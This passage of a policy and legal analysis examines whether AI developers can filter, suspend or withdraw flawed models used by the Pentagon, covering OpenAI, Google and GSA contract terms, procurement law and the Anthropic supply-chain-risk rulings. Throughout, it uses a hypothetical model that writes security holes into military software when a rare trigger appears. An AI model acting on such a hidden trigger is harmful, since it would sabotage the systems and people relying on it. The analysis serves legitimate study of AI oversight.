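OpenAI relies more on its deployment design, in which it runs the filters and involves its cleared staff. The models run only in the cloud, which rules out "edge devices" such as a drone's onboard computer. OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its safety stack and says it could terminate the contract if the government violated the terms.

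OpenAI's discretion over its filters may conflict with the Pentagon's permission to use its models for all lawful purposes. If a filter blocked a lawful request that OpenAI considers surveillance, OpenAI could cite its discretion, and the Pentagon could answer that it had paid for every lawful use. Mowshowitz reports that both sides in the Anthropic negotiations cared about the wording because of a belief that an "all lawful use" clause would forbid a developer from deliberately building filters to refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests. OpenAI apparently expects the Pentagon to respect its filters' refusals, but the published paragraphs do not establish whether the Pentagon must.

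On the published terms, OpenAI should find it easier to defend a filter that blocks the trigger for a flaw than one that enforces a moral objection. A request that makes the model write security holes into military software is not "otherwise safe", and blocking it does not stop the Pentagon from pursuing a lawful purpose.

On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment in which the Pentagon agreed not to use the system intentionally for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought commercially. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army quoted by Mowshowitz, thought the new language an improvement if both sides acted in good faith. But he also showed how a determined government lawyer could get around it by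 arguing that analysing purchased location data is not "surveillance", because US intelligence law gives that word a narrow technical meaning.

OpenAI also says the agreement holds the Pentagon to surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, even if the government later relaxes them. According to Mowshowitz, almost all the legal opinions on this claim contradict it. The claim is most plausible for autonomous weapons, because the contract cites the Pentagon's directive by its date, 25 January 2023. The surveillance paragraph cites laws and an executive order without specifying which version applies.

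### What the freedom-of-information suit has produced

The Intercept, a news organisation, sued the Pentagon under the Freedom of Information Act in April 2026 and has obtained contract texts, but so much is blacked out that they leave open what a developer can refuse or stop. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages covering the 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and later amendments.

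Only one of the documents, an OpenAI amendment dated 27 February, reflects a deployment on classified networks. It provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, which supports the company's statement about cleared staff. The government blacked out every word in the amendment's "System Oversight" section, which would be a natural place for any right OpenAI has to suspend a version or see how the military uses it.

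The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received on Google and xAI. This is weak evidence of a difference between the companies, because in September The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release their classified-network agreements.

Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a contract version labelled P00003 contains a Pentagon request for OpenAI technology with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003. OpenAI says it rejected the "minimal refusal rates" language and that the version containing it is an early draft. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and a Justice Department lawyer at first confirmed that this version was the signed one. The lawyer withdrew the confirmation hours later,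 after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

The lawyer's first answer and the signed February document make The Intercept's reading reasonable. OpenAI's denial is also specific, and a false denial would be easy to expose if the executed contract became public. Until then, the safest conclusion is that the Pentagon asked for such a model and OpenAI denies agreeing to supply one. The request matters because refusals trained into the weights remain in every copy, including copies the developer can no longer reach.

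### Google and the May 2026 agreements

Google's April 2026 agreement reportedly gives the developer less control. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* confirmed through a source that the agreement allows "all lawful use" of Gemini, including in classified settings. The article also cites The Information, which first reported the deal, as saying that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Google reportedly has no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions.

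Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticised the deal for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company still supported the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Both statements could be true, because a contract can include aspirations that neither party can enforce.

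If Google discovered a flaw, it could offer the Pentagon a filter, and the reported terms would not stop it from sending a warning. But the Pentagon could ask Google to loosen a filter that blocked too many harmless requests. It could also call its continued use of the flawed version during a mission an operational decision, which Google cannot veto. Google may still have a right to retire a faulty product, but the reports do not mention one.

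On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use AI on its classified networks. Four of them develop AI models: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now includes xAI) and the start-up Reflection. The others were Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon's cloud business and the chipmaker Nvidia. The Pentagon said the agreements allowed "lawful operational use" but disclosed almost nothing else about them. In July Warren requested the full contracts and asked whether all eight companies had the same terms and whether OpenAI's had changed since February. She set a deadline of 20 July.

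Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle sell computing power and host other companies' models. If the Pentagon buys a model through one of them, its contract may be only with the host, and the developer would have to rely on its own agreement with that host. Reflection had not publicly released a model when it signed. Nvidia publishes the weights of many of its models, and if the Pentagon chose one of those, Nvidia could not effectively withdraw it.

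The table shows what is known about each agreement. "Published" means OpenAI or the Pentagon has stated the term publicly, "reported" means it comes from press reports, and "inferred" means it follows from the other terms or from how the system works.

| Agreement | Uses allowed | Who controls the filters | Could the developer stop a flawed version? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2025 | All but mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (court finding) | Not Anthropic, on Pentagon systems (court finding) | Only if the Pentagon agreed (inferred) |
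| OpenAI, February 2026 | All lawful purposes, with some stated limits (published) | OpenAI (published) | Perhaps, by blocking requests (inferred) |
| Google, April 2026 | All lawful uses (reported) | Google, which must adjust them on request (reported) | Probably only if the Pentagon agreed (inferred) |
| Eight companies, May 2026 | "Lawful operational use" (published) | Not public | Not public |

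Pentagon officials meanwhile announced on 31 August that ChatGPT and Grok had joined Gemini on the department's internal AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). With more models to choose from, the Pentagon has less need to offer any single developer generous terms.

### Why a federal contractor cannot simply walk away

The government can end an ordinary federal procurement contract whenever it likes, under a clause called termination for convenience, and pay for the work done so far. The contractor normally has no matching right. OpenAI introduced its right to terminate with the words "As with any contract", but that does not describe ordinary federal procurement. Many contracts also give the government options to extend them on terms fixed in advance, and a contractor cannot decline an option that the government has properly exercised.

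A contractor that believes an agency has broken the contract must follow the standard disputes procedure:

1. The contractor sends a written claim to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the agency.
2. The officer decides the claim, normally within 60 days, although a large claim can take longer.
3. If the contractor disagrees, it can appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the US Court of Federal Claims within 12 months.

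The standard clause requires the contractor to "proceed diligently with performance" until the dispute is over. A developer that accused an agency of forbidden surveillance would therefore have to keep supplying the model while an employee of that agency considered the complaint. If the developer stopped and later lost the dispute, the government could end the contract for cause and charge it the extra cost of a replacement.

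The usual wording requires a contractor to keep working during disputes "arising under" the contract, meaning those that one of its clauses can resolve. A serious breach by the government may fall outside that wording, and courts have sometimes excused a contractor that stopped work because of one. A broader version, which the Pentagon can use for work vital to national security, also covers disputes "relating to" the contract and largely removes this exception. Under either version, the contractor has to decide whether to stop before it knows whether a judge will agree that the breach was serious enough.

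Developers also cannot rely on the suspension rights in their standard terms, which federal rules call commercial supplier agreements. A memorandum from the procurement chief of the General Services Administration (GSA), *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), defines these agreements to include terms of service and end-user licences. GSA negotiates contracts that agencies across the government buy from, and its standard clause has long barred vendors from unilaterally revoking or suspending the government's rights except as the contract itself allows. A vendor that believes an agency is in breach must use the disputes procedure and keep performing. GSA has been rewriting its acquisition rules in 2026, so the current wording may differ.

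Under its terms for Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic can suspend a customer when it reasonably believes there is a risk to the services. If an agency bought Claude through a GSA contract, the government's terms would take priority over that right. Anthropic would have to negotiate the same right into the government contract or do without it.

These rules restrict a developer less when the problem is a flaw in the model. The duty to perform requires the developer to deliver what the contract describes, which presumably does not include software that inserts security holes. A developer that withdrew the flawed version and supplied a corrected one the same day could argue that it was performing the contract. A developer with no replacement ready would have a weaker case, especially if the agency preferred the flawed version to none.

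### Prototype agreements

The Pentagon's 2025 deals with Anthropic and OpenAI are "other transaction" agreements. Congress created this category to let the Pentagon buy prototypes from companies that avoid ordinary government contracts. The standard procurement clauses and the Contract Disputes Act, which sets the usual procedure for claims, do not automatically apply to these agreements, so the parties negotiate their own terms for ending the agreement and settling disputes.

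| Term | Ordinary purchase through GSA | Ordinary Pentagon contract | Prototype agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government may end the contract for convenience | Yes | Yes | If the parties include it |
| Contractor must keep performing during a dispute | Yes | Yes | If the parties include it |
| Government's terms override the vendor's standard terms | Yes | Yes, where they conflict with federal law | If the parties include it |
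| GSA's AI clause | Yes, if the purchase is within its scope | No | No |

Documents obtained by The Intercept show that OpenAI's classified-network terms amended its 2025 prototype deal. OpenAI's claim that it can terminate for breach is more plausible under such a deal than under an ordinary contract, because the company could have negotiated that right. But the Pentagon could equally have insisted that OpenAI keep working during a dispute, and the released pages do not show what the two sides agreed.

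A prototype agreement may also be temporary. If the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can move to full production under another flexible agreement or an ordinary procurement contract. An ordinary contract would include the standard disputes clause, so a developer could lose its right to leave just as the military came to depend on its model. The Pentagon has not said publicly which kind of agreement it signed with each of the eight companies in May.

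### Whether termination would remove a running copy

If the Pentagon used OpenAI's model for surveillance that their agreement forbids and OpenAI terminated the agreement, OpenAI's duty to supply the model and the Pentagon's permission to use it would normally end. Termination would not delete the model, however. OpenAI's cleared staff might shut it down before they left if they could operate the servers. If Microsoft or a government team ran the servers, the model would keep answering requests until the operator stopped it.

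Ending the contract could temporarily reduce safeguards if the Pentagon kept its copy of the model running. OpenAI's engineers would presumably lose access to the classified network, and the company would stop updating its filters. OpenAI could sue, but the likely remedy against the government would be money.

The Pentagon was slow to remove Claude even though it was the Pentagon's own decision to stop using it. A military that wanted to keep a model would have much less reason to remove it quickly.

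OpenAI's stated right to terminate also does not cover flaws in a model. It applies when the government violates the terms, and an agency that unknowingly runs a faulty version has not violated them. To deal with the model that writes code with security holes in response to a rare trigger, OpenAI would have to use its filters, ask the Pentagon to stop using it, or rely on a right it has not made public.

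A contract could deal with both problems by requiring the government to stop using and delete any faulty version, as well as any copy left after termination. GSA's draft AI clause of March 2026 required contractors to erase all government data when a contract ended and to certify in writing that they had done so, but it did not require the government to erase a model.

### The General Services Administration's AI clause

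GSA released that draft on 6 March 2026, a week after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, and planned to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule, the catalogue of contracts agencies use to buy commercial products. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an "irrevocable" licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the duration of the contract. It also said that the system "must not refuse" requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies, and that the clause would override any conflicting commercial terms.

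Together these terms would have left a developer little room to object to a lawful use, but they would not have given the government the model's weights. The licence covered operating and accessing the system "through agreed-upon methods", so an agency that used a model over the internet would still have depended on the developer's servers. If the developer switched the model off, it might breach the contract, but the agency would have no copy to run.

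GSA wrote that the ban on refusals should not be read to require retraining the model or altering its weights. A vendor would have had to remove filters that enforced its usage policy, but could have kept refusals trained into the model. It could probably also have kept a filter that blocked inputs triggering a flaw, because blocking malfunctioning output corrects a fault rather than applying a discretionary policy.

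Before discontinuing a version in use, the draft required the contractor to make a "reasonable effort" to give the government at least 30 days with both the old model and a major new one, or 15 days for a minor update. In an emergency, the flawed version would remain available during that period. A developer could argue that running a dangerous model for another month was not reasonable, but the draft had no express exception for safety. An agency and a contractor could have added one to an individual order, since the draft let them revise the licence and replacement terms by mutual agreement.

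Industry objected strongly. GSA postponed the clause and extended the comment period to 3 April, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). On 17 June, GSA published a revised draft for comment in the notice *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026).

The law firm Crowell compared the two drafts in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The June version restricted the government's licence to the purposes and scope of each contract, and to the model's commercially available features. It confirmed that the contractor kept ownership of the model and did not have to disclose its weights. It also required an agency to give a contractor written notice and a chance to fix the problem before charging it for removing a model that broke the rules on bias. In August,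 the Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), a trade group for government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but still found some of the duties on developers of open-weight models unworkable.

GSA issued the final clause in late September as a class deviation, a change to its rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The deviation took effect on 19 October and stays in force until GSA rescinds it or makes it a formal regulation (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). GSA planned to add the clause to the Schedule on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts, but under the general rule that Koses sets out, the contractor should receive something in return. Neither Will nor Wiley reports that the final clause restores the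 irrevocable licence. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) found that some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

The final version strengthened the government's power to suspend use of a model. The June draft let an agency suspend a model until the contractor had dealt with performance problems, whereas the final clause lets it suspend use "at any time". Will mentions no similar right for the developer. As Wiley explains, the clause also takes precedence over conflicting terms of service, so a developer cannot give itself such a right through the terms on its website.

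The clause may not bind every developer whose model an agency uses. Wiley notes that the clause defines subcontractors as companies that process, transmit or handle government data. On Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic runs no servers and sees no prompts. If an agency bought Claude there through a reseller, Anthropic could argue that it was not a subcontractor. The reseller would still have to provide the agency with a working model, and would be responsible to the agency if Anthropic persuaded Amazon to withdraw a version.

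Contractors must also tell the government within seven days about any material change that makes a model less safe or less truthful. The duty is written for updates, such as a new version with weaker safeguards. A developer that finds an old flaw in an unchanged model could reasonably doubt whether the deadline applies, but it would be unwise to wait for legal advice before telling the agency.

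## When a developer and the US government disagree

If a federal agency kept running a flawed model after the developer asked it to stop, the developer probably could not get a court to end the use. Federal law generally lets the government use other people's technology and pay for it afterwards. The government may also be able to order a company to keep supplying a product, and it can bar a company it distrusts from its supply chain. No developer is known to have tried to take a model away from an agency that wanted to keep it. The main real test was the reverse case, in February 2026, when the government ordered its own agencies to remove Claude. Anthropic had already offered to help the Pentagon do so.

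### Money instead of an injunction

A private company that infringes a patent or copyright risks an injunction, but the federal government does not. Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, the owner's only remedy is to sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". The same section protects a contractor that uses the invention or copies the work for the government with its "authorization or consent". A developer therefore could not easily avoid this limit by suing Palantir or Amazon for running a model on the Pentagon's behalf.

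The government's protection can also affect disputes between private companies. In 2005, when the patent owner NTP was seeking an injunction against the BlackBerry email service, the Justice Department asked the court to make sure that government users kept access. The companies settled before the judge decided. If a developer sued a cloud company over a flawed model, the government could ask the judge to exempt its own users from any order.

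*Bitmanagement v. United States* shows how section 1498 works for software. The US Navy installed a 3D-viewing program made by Bitmanagement, a German company, on hundreds of thousands of computers. Bitmanagement had allowed this on the understanding that the Navy would use a tracking tool to limit how many people ran the program at once, but the Navy did not. In 2021 the Federal Circuit held that the tracking was a condition of the licence, so the Navy had infringed the copyright. Bitmanagement then won $154,400, far less than it had sought.

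A developer could require, as a condition of the government's licence, that use of a version end after a safety notice. If an agency kept using that version, the developer might win a finding of infringement and a payment some years later. The payment might be small, because the court estimates what the two sides would have agreed for a licence, and few buyers would pay much for a model that writes security holes into code. The government might therefore owe less for continuing to use a model with a more serious flaw.

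All of this assumes that the developer owns a copyright in the weights, which is doubtful. Trade secret law gives the developer a better claim against a private host, but section 1498 does not mention trade secrets, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act exempts "otherwise lawful" activity by government bodies. The Constitution still requires the government to pay for property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for this purpose. But the Court refused to block the government's use of Monsanto's data, because the company could seek compensation afterwards.

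No court appears to have applied these rules to model weights. A developer might argue that running a model after the licence has ended is not "otherwise lawful". The government would reply that this is at most a breach of contract, for which the remedy is again money. In *Megapulse v. Lewis* (1982), the D.C. Circuit let a company ask a district court to stop the Coast Guard from disclosing the company's technical data. The case would help a developer more against disclosure of the weights than against continued use, since an agency that runs a model on a closed network is not disclosing them.

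### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the military could get supplies ahead of civilian buyers. The Act lets the President require a company to accept a contract needed for national defence and perform it before its other work. The President can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them.

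The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 priority orders a year under the Act, and suppliers rarely object. A company that wilfully refuses an order commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison or a $10,000 fine. The government can also ask a judge to order the company to comply.

The Act would matter most for a model on the developer's own servers. If the developer wanted to switch off a flawed version and an agency wanted to keep using it, a priority order might require the developer to keep it running. The Pentagon would not need such an order for a copy of Claude Gov that already runs on a classified network, because Anthropic cannot switch that copy off, but it might want one to obtain the next version.

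In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. It is disputed whether the Act lets the government change a product's terms as well as have its orders filled first. The Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term, and that it had never sold Claude without limits. The Pentagon could have answered that the policy was plainly negotiable, because Anthropic had already given military users fewer restrictions than commercial ones.

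The answer might also depend on how much work the order required. The two limits existed only in the contract, so Anthropic could have dropped them without changing the model. An order to retrain Claude to refuse fewer requests would have required Anthropic to make a new product. Anthropic could also have claimed that such an order was unconstitutional because it forced the company to express values it rejects. Courts have not settled whether training a model counts as expression.

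The government would also have to present an order to hand over weights as a purchase, because the President's power to requisition property under the original Act expired in 1953. A developer that sells only access over the internet could respond that it does not supply weights. Anthropic would find that harder to argue, because it already delivers weights for Pentagon systems.

The government could also use the Act to speed up a repair by placing a priority order for a corrected version, which the developer would have to put ahead of other customers' orders. The Act gives companies some protection from lawsuits over what they do to comply with an order, but it is unclear whether this would cover harm from a flaw the company had warned about.

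The government never carried out its threat against Anthropic, so none of these arguments has reached a judge.

### From the ultimatum to the designations

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI portal. The Pentagon asked to be allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language over the next three months.

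Amodei defended the limits partly on grounds of reliability. In a 15 January email, he told Michael that they came from Anthropic's understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing military operations. In effect, Anthropic was saying that Claude was not good enough to choose targets by itself. That is close to a warning about a flaw, but the Pentagon treated it as a claim to a veto. A developer that warns of a real defect could get the same reaction, particularly if the defect matters most in combat.

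Amodei also repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon off Claude if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong supplier.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to an account that the government did not dispute. He then gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses", and threatened otherwise to either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The California court later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to national security.

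Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He warned Anthropic to be helpful during that period or face "major civil and criminal consequences".

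A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. He also said that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, so the government was requiring the company to continue its service despite the ban on contractors.

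Hegseth signed the formal determination under two statutes on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts.

### How long removal took

Many civilian agencies cut off Claude within days. The California court collected their announcements and internal messages, which include dates for several of the cutoffs. The Pentagon's entry comes from remarks Michael made to reporters.

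| Organisation | What it did | Date in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Office of Personnel Management | Announced that it had blocked Claude | 27 February |
| General Services Administration | Announced the immediate suspension of all Anthropic models on USAi, its AI platform for agencies | 27 February |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Suspended access | 3 March |
| Treasury | Had no Anthropic models left in its systems | By the end of the week of 2 March |
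| Pentagon | Had moved about 90% of classified work to other models | 10 September |

Some agencies began cutting off Claude before they knew what depended on it. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was disabling Claude, and its staff were told on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The Department of Homeland Security's leaders ordered firewall blocks, which stop people from reaching a service without removing anything. Much of the civilian use probably consisted of requests that staff sent to a model running elsewhere, which a firewall can block.

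In a memorandum, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department's components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks "as soon as practical" and within 180 days. The California court dates the memorandum to 5 March, while the D.C. Circuit's opinion, as Bot Mutiny reports it, gives 6 March. The deadline was therefore 1 or 2 September.

The Pentagon apparently missed the deadline. Michael's figure of 90% came about a week later and covered only classified work, the rest of which was due to move by the end of the month. If it did, moving the classified systems took about seven months from the President's order. No public record confirms that the move was completed or gives a figure for all the department's systems.

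Some units may have slowed the removal of Claude while litigation left the legal position uncertain, although the Pentagon could have continued it throughout. On 26 March the California court issued a preliminary injunction against the President's and Hegseth's directives and one of the two designations. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude and expressly left the department free to change suppliers. The other designation remained in force because the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to pause it, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported.

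Replacing the model took seven months, even with the developer offering to help, and the military was allowed to keep using it in the meantime. An emergency stop could be much faster.

### Two statutes and two rulings

The two designations concerned the same company and the same conduct, but Congress defined "supply chain risk" differently in the two statutes.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
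| --- | --- | --- |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Stages covered | From design to maintenance | From design to "disposition, or retirement" |
| Court that hears a challenge | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |
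| Result for Anthropic | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. Congress had passed that law in 2010 out of concern about attacks through global supply chains, and the Pentagon's instructions had described the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The statute also required the Pentagon to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and the record did not show which alternatives it had considered. Lin also held that Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors went beyond the statute.

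Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael had complained in his memorandum of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government said it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract terms quietly. But it had also told the court it feared Anthropic would secretly alter a future model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin concluded from this that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by accepting the terms.

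Her judgment cancelled the section 3252 designation but not the one under section 4713. The title of *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) refers to the latter as "the Designation It Leaves Standing".

Four weeks later the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld that second designation. Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets an agency bar a supplier from its contracts and from subcontracts under them. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the law can apply to a supplier without a bad motive. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Under those definitions, a company that trains its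 model to decline certain tasks is manipulating the product to deny its use.

Anthropic had argued that it had no way to reach a deployed copy. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon will always need new versions. Its decision did not depend on a hidden switch, and it accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

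The majority also disagreed with Lin about why the Pentagon had acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Katsas points out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in July 2025. Negotiations continued even after Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI weapons in January. The Pentagon acted only after Anthropic had refused the contract term.

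The timing alone cannot settle this, because Amodei's refusal was also a public statement. The Pentagon's earlier tolerance of Anthropic's campaigning supports the D.C. Circuit's view. Michael's complaints about the press support Lin's, as does his optimistic email of 4 March, which suggests that the contract dispute was nearly resolved when the designation arrived.

The two rulings are compatible in how they read the statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, whose definition is narrower. Anthropic won in California but remained excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain.

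### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought section 4713 did not cover Anthropic. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, the statute was meant to cover "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. Since she would have decided the case on the statute, she did not decide the First Amendment claim.

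Henderson also said that, under the majority's reading, a contractor would become a risk as soon as it was willing and able to enforce a limit that the Pentagon considered unreasonable. The company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk designation.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also objects that Hegseth skipped the advance notice that Congress required and cited urgency in a single sentence. The majority had treated any such error as harmless because the Pentagon sent Anthropic its reasons on 19 March, considered the company's reply and rejected it on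 3 June.

In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements about the law point to a different kind of threat. This objection is reasonable for "manipulate", which has both a neutral and a sinister meaning. It is weaker for "any person", because Congress chose that phrase in 2018 even though the earlier statute had said "an adversary".

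The court had not ruled on the petition for a rehearing by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant it. Morse relies on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts rarely grant such petitions. If the court agrees to rehear the case, it would ordinarily set aside the panel's judgment in the meantime, but the Pentagon's designation would stay in force unless the judges also suspended it.

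### What the ruling means for a right to withdraw

A developer might ask for a clause that lets it retire any seriously faulty model version and requires the Pentagon to stop using that version within three days. On the D.C. Circuit's reading, the clause itself might be evidence of a supply chain risk. Section 4713 covers manipulating the "maintenance, disposition, or retirement" of a product to "deny" its use. The developer's motive does not matter, so withdrawing a model to protect soldiers would fit those words about as well as withdrawing it to stop a war.

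Before excluding a developer because of the clause, the Secretary would also have to find that exclusion was necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The judges in Anthropic's case considered limits on lawful military operations and past refusals by the model, and a court might see a clause about defects differently. But the majority deferred considerably to the Pentagon on both findings. It accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining each contractor's use of Claude. A Secretary who already wanted to exclude a developer could probably use the clause as a reason.

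The Pentagon has a serious argument for reading the statute this way. A commander who builds a plan around a model needs to know that the next version will do the same job. A developer that announces what it will refuse to do gives the Pentagon good reason to expect it to refuse. Michael wrote that Anthropic's questions about a military operation had raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. The Pentagon does not have to wait for the software to stop working in combat before acting on those doubts.

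The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, argues that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but cannot become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". He reasons that voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but have no power over a software company's chief executive.

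Thayer's argument applies less well to a company that offered to leave. The Pentagon could have ended its agreement with Anthropic and bought from someone else. Lin called the Pentagon "undisputedly free" to choose its suppliers, and Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, observed that it had used a rarely invoked statute when it could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement. The government's best reply is that Claude reached the military largely through other companies' products, so ending its own agreement would not have removed the model. But the Pentagon could have told those companies not to use Claude in military systems without declaring Anthropic a security risk.

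CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, objects that the ruling turns a defence against foreign espionage into a way of coercing American suppliers. CCIA has an interest in the outcome, because its members sell to the government and want to keep control of their licence terms. Its objection is still strong where safety is concerned. Every developer of closed models decides how the next version will behave, whatever its contract says. A developer that keeps quiet has the same power as one that openly reserves a right to withdraw faulty versions, but gives the Pentagon less reason to exclude it. If suppliers kept quiet for that reason, the Pentagon would know less about what they would do in an emergency.

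A clause limited to faults that the Pentagon's own testers could reproduce would carry less risk, because it would be hard to accuse the developer of denying the military the use of a product. However, the flawed version would keep running if the testers were slow or disagreed with the developer.

Exclusion can also cost a developer far more than its military contracts. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures, if fully upheld, could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it, worried about being associated with it. One partner had already switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Those figures reflect the President's order and Hegseth's wider ban as well as the designations, and Anthropic had an incentive to stress its losses.

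If a Claude Gov version were writing security holes into military software and the Pentagon refused to stop using it, Anthropic would have to weigh those costs before making the dispute public. It could first take the evidence to the Pentagon's inspector general, or to the congressional committees that oversee the armed forces and can receive classified information. Both could demand an explanation from the officials who kept the model in use, though neither could simply switch it off.
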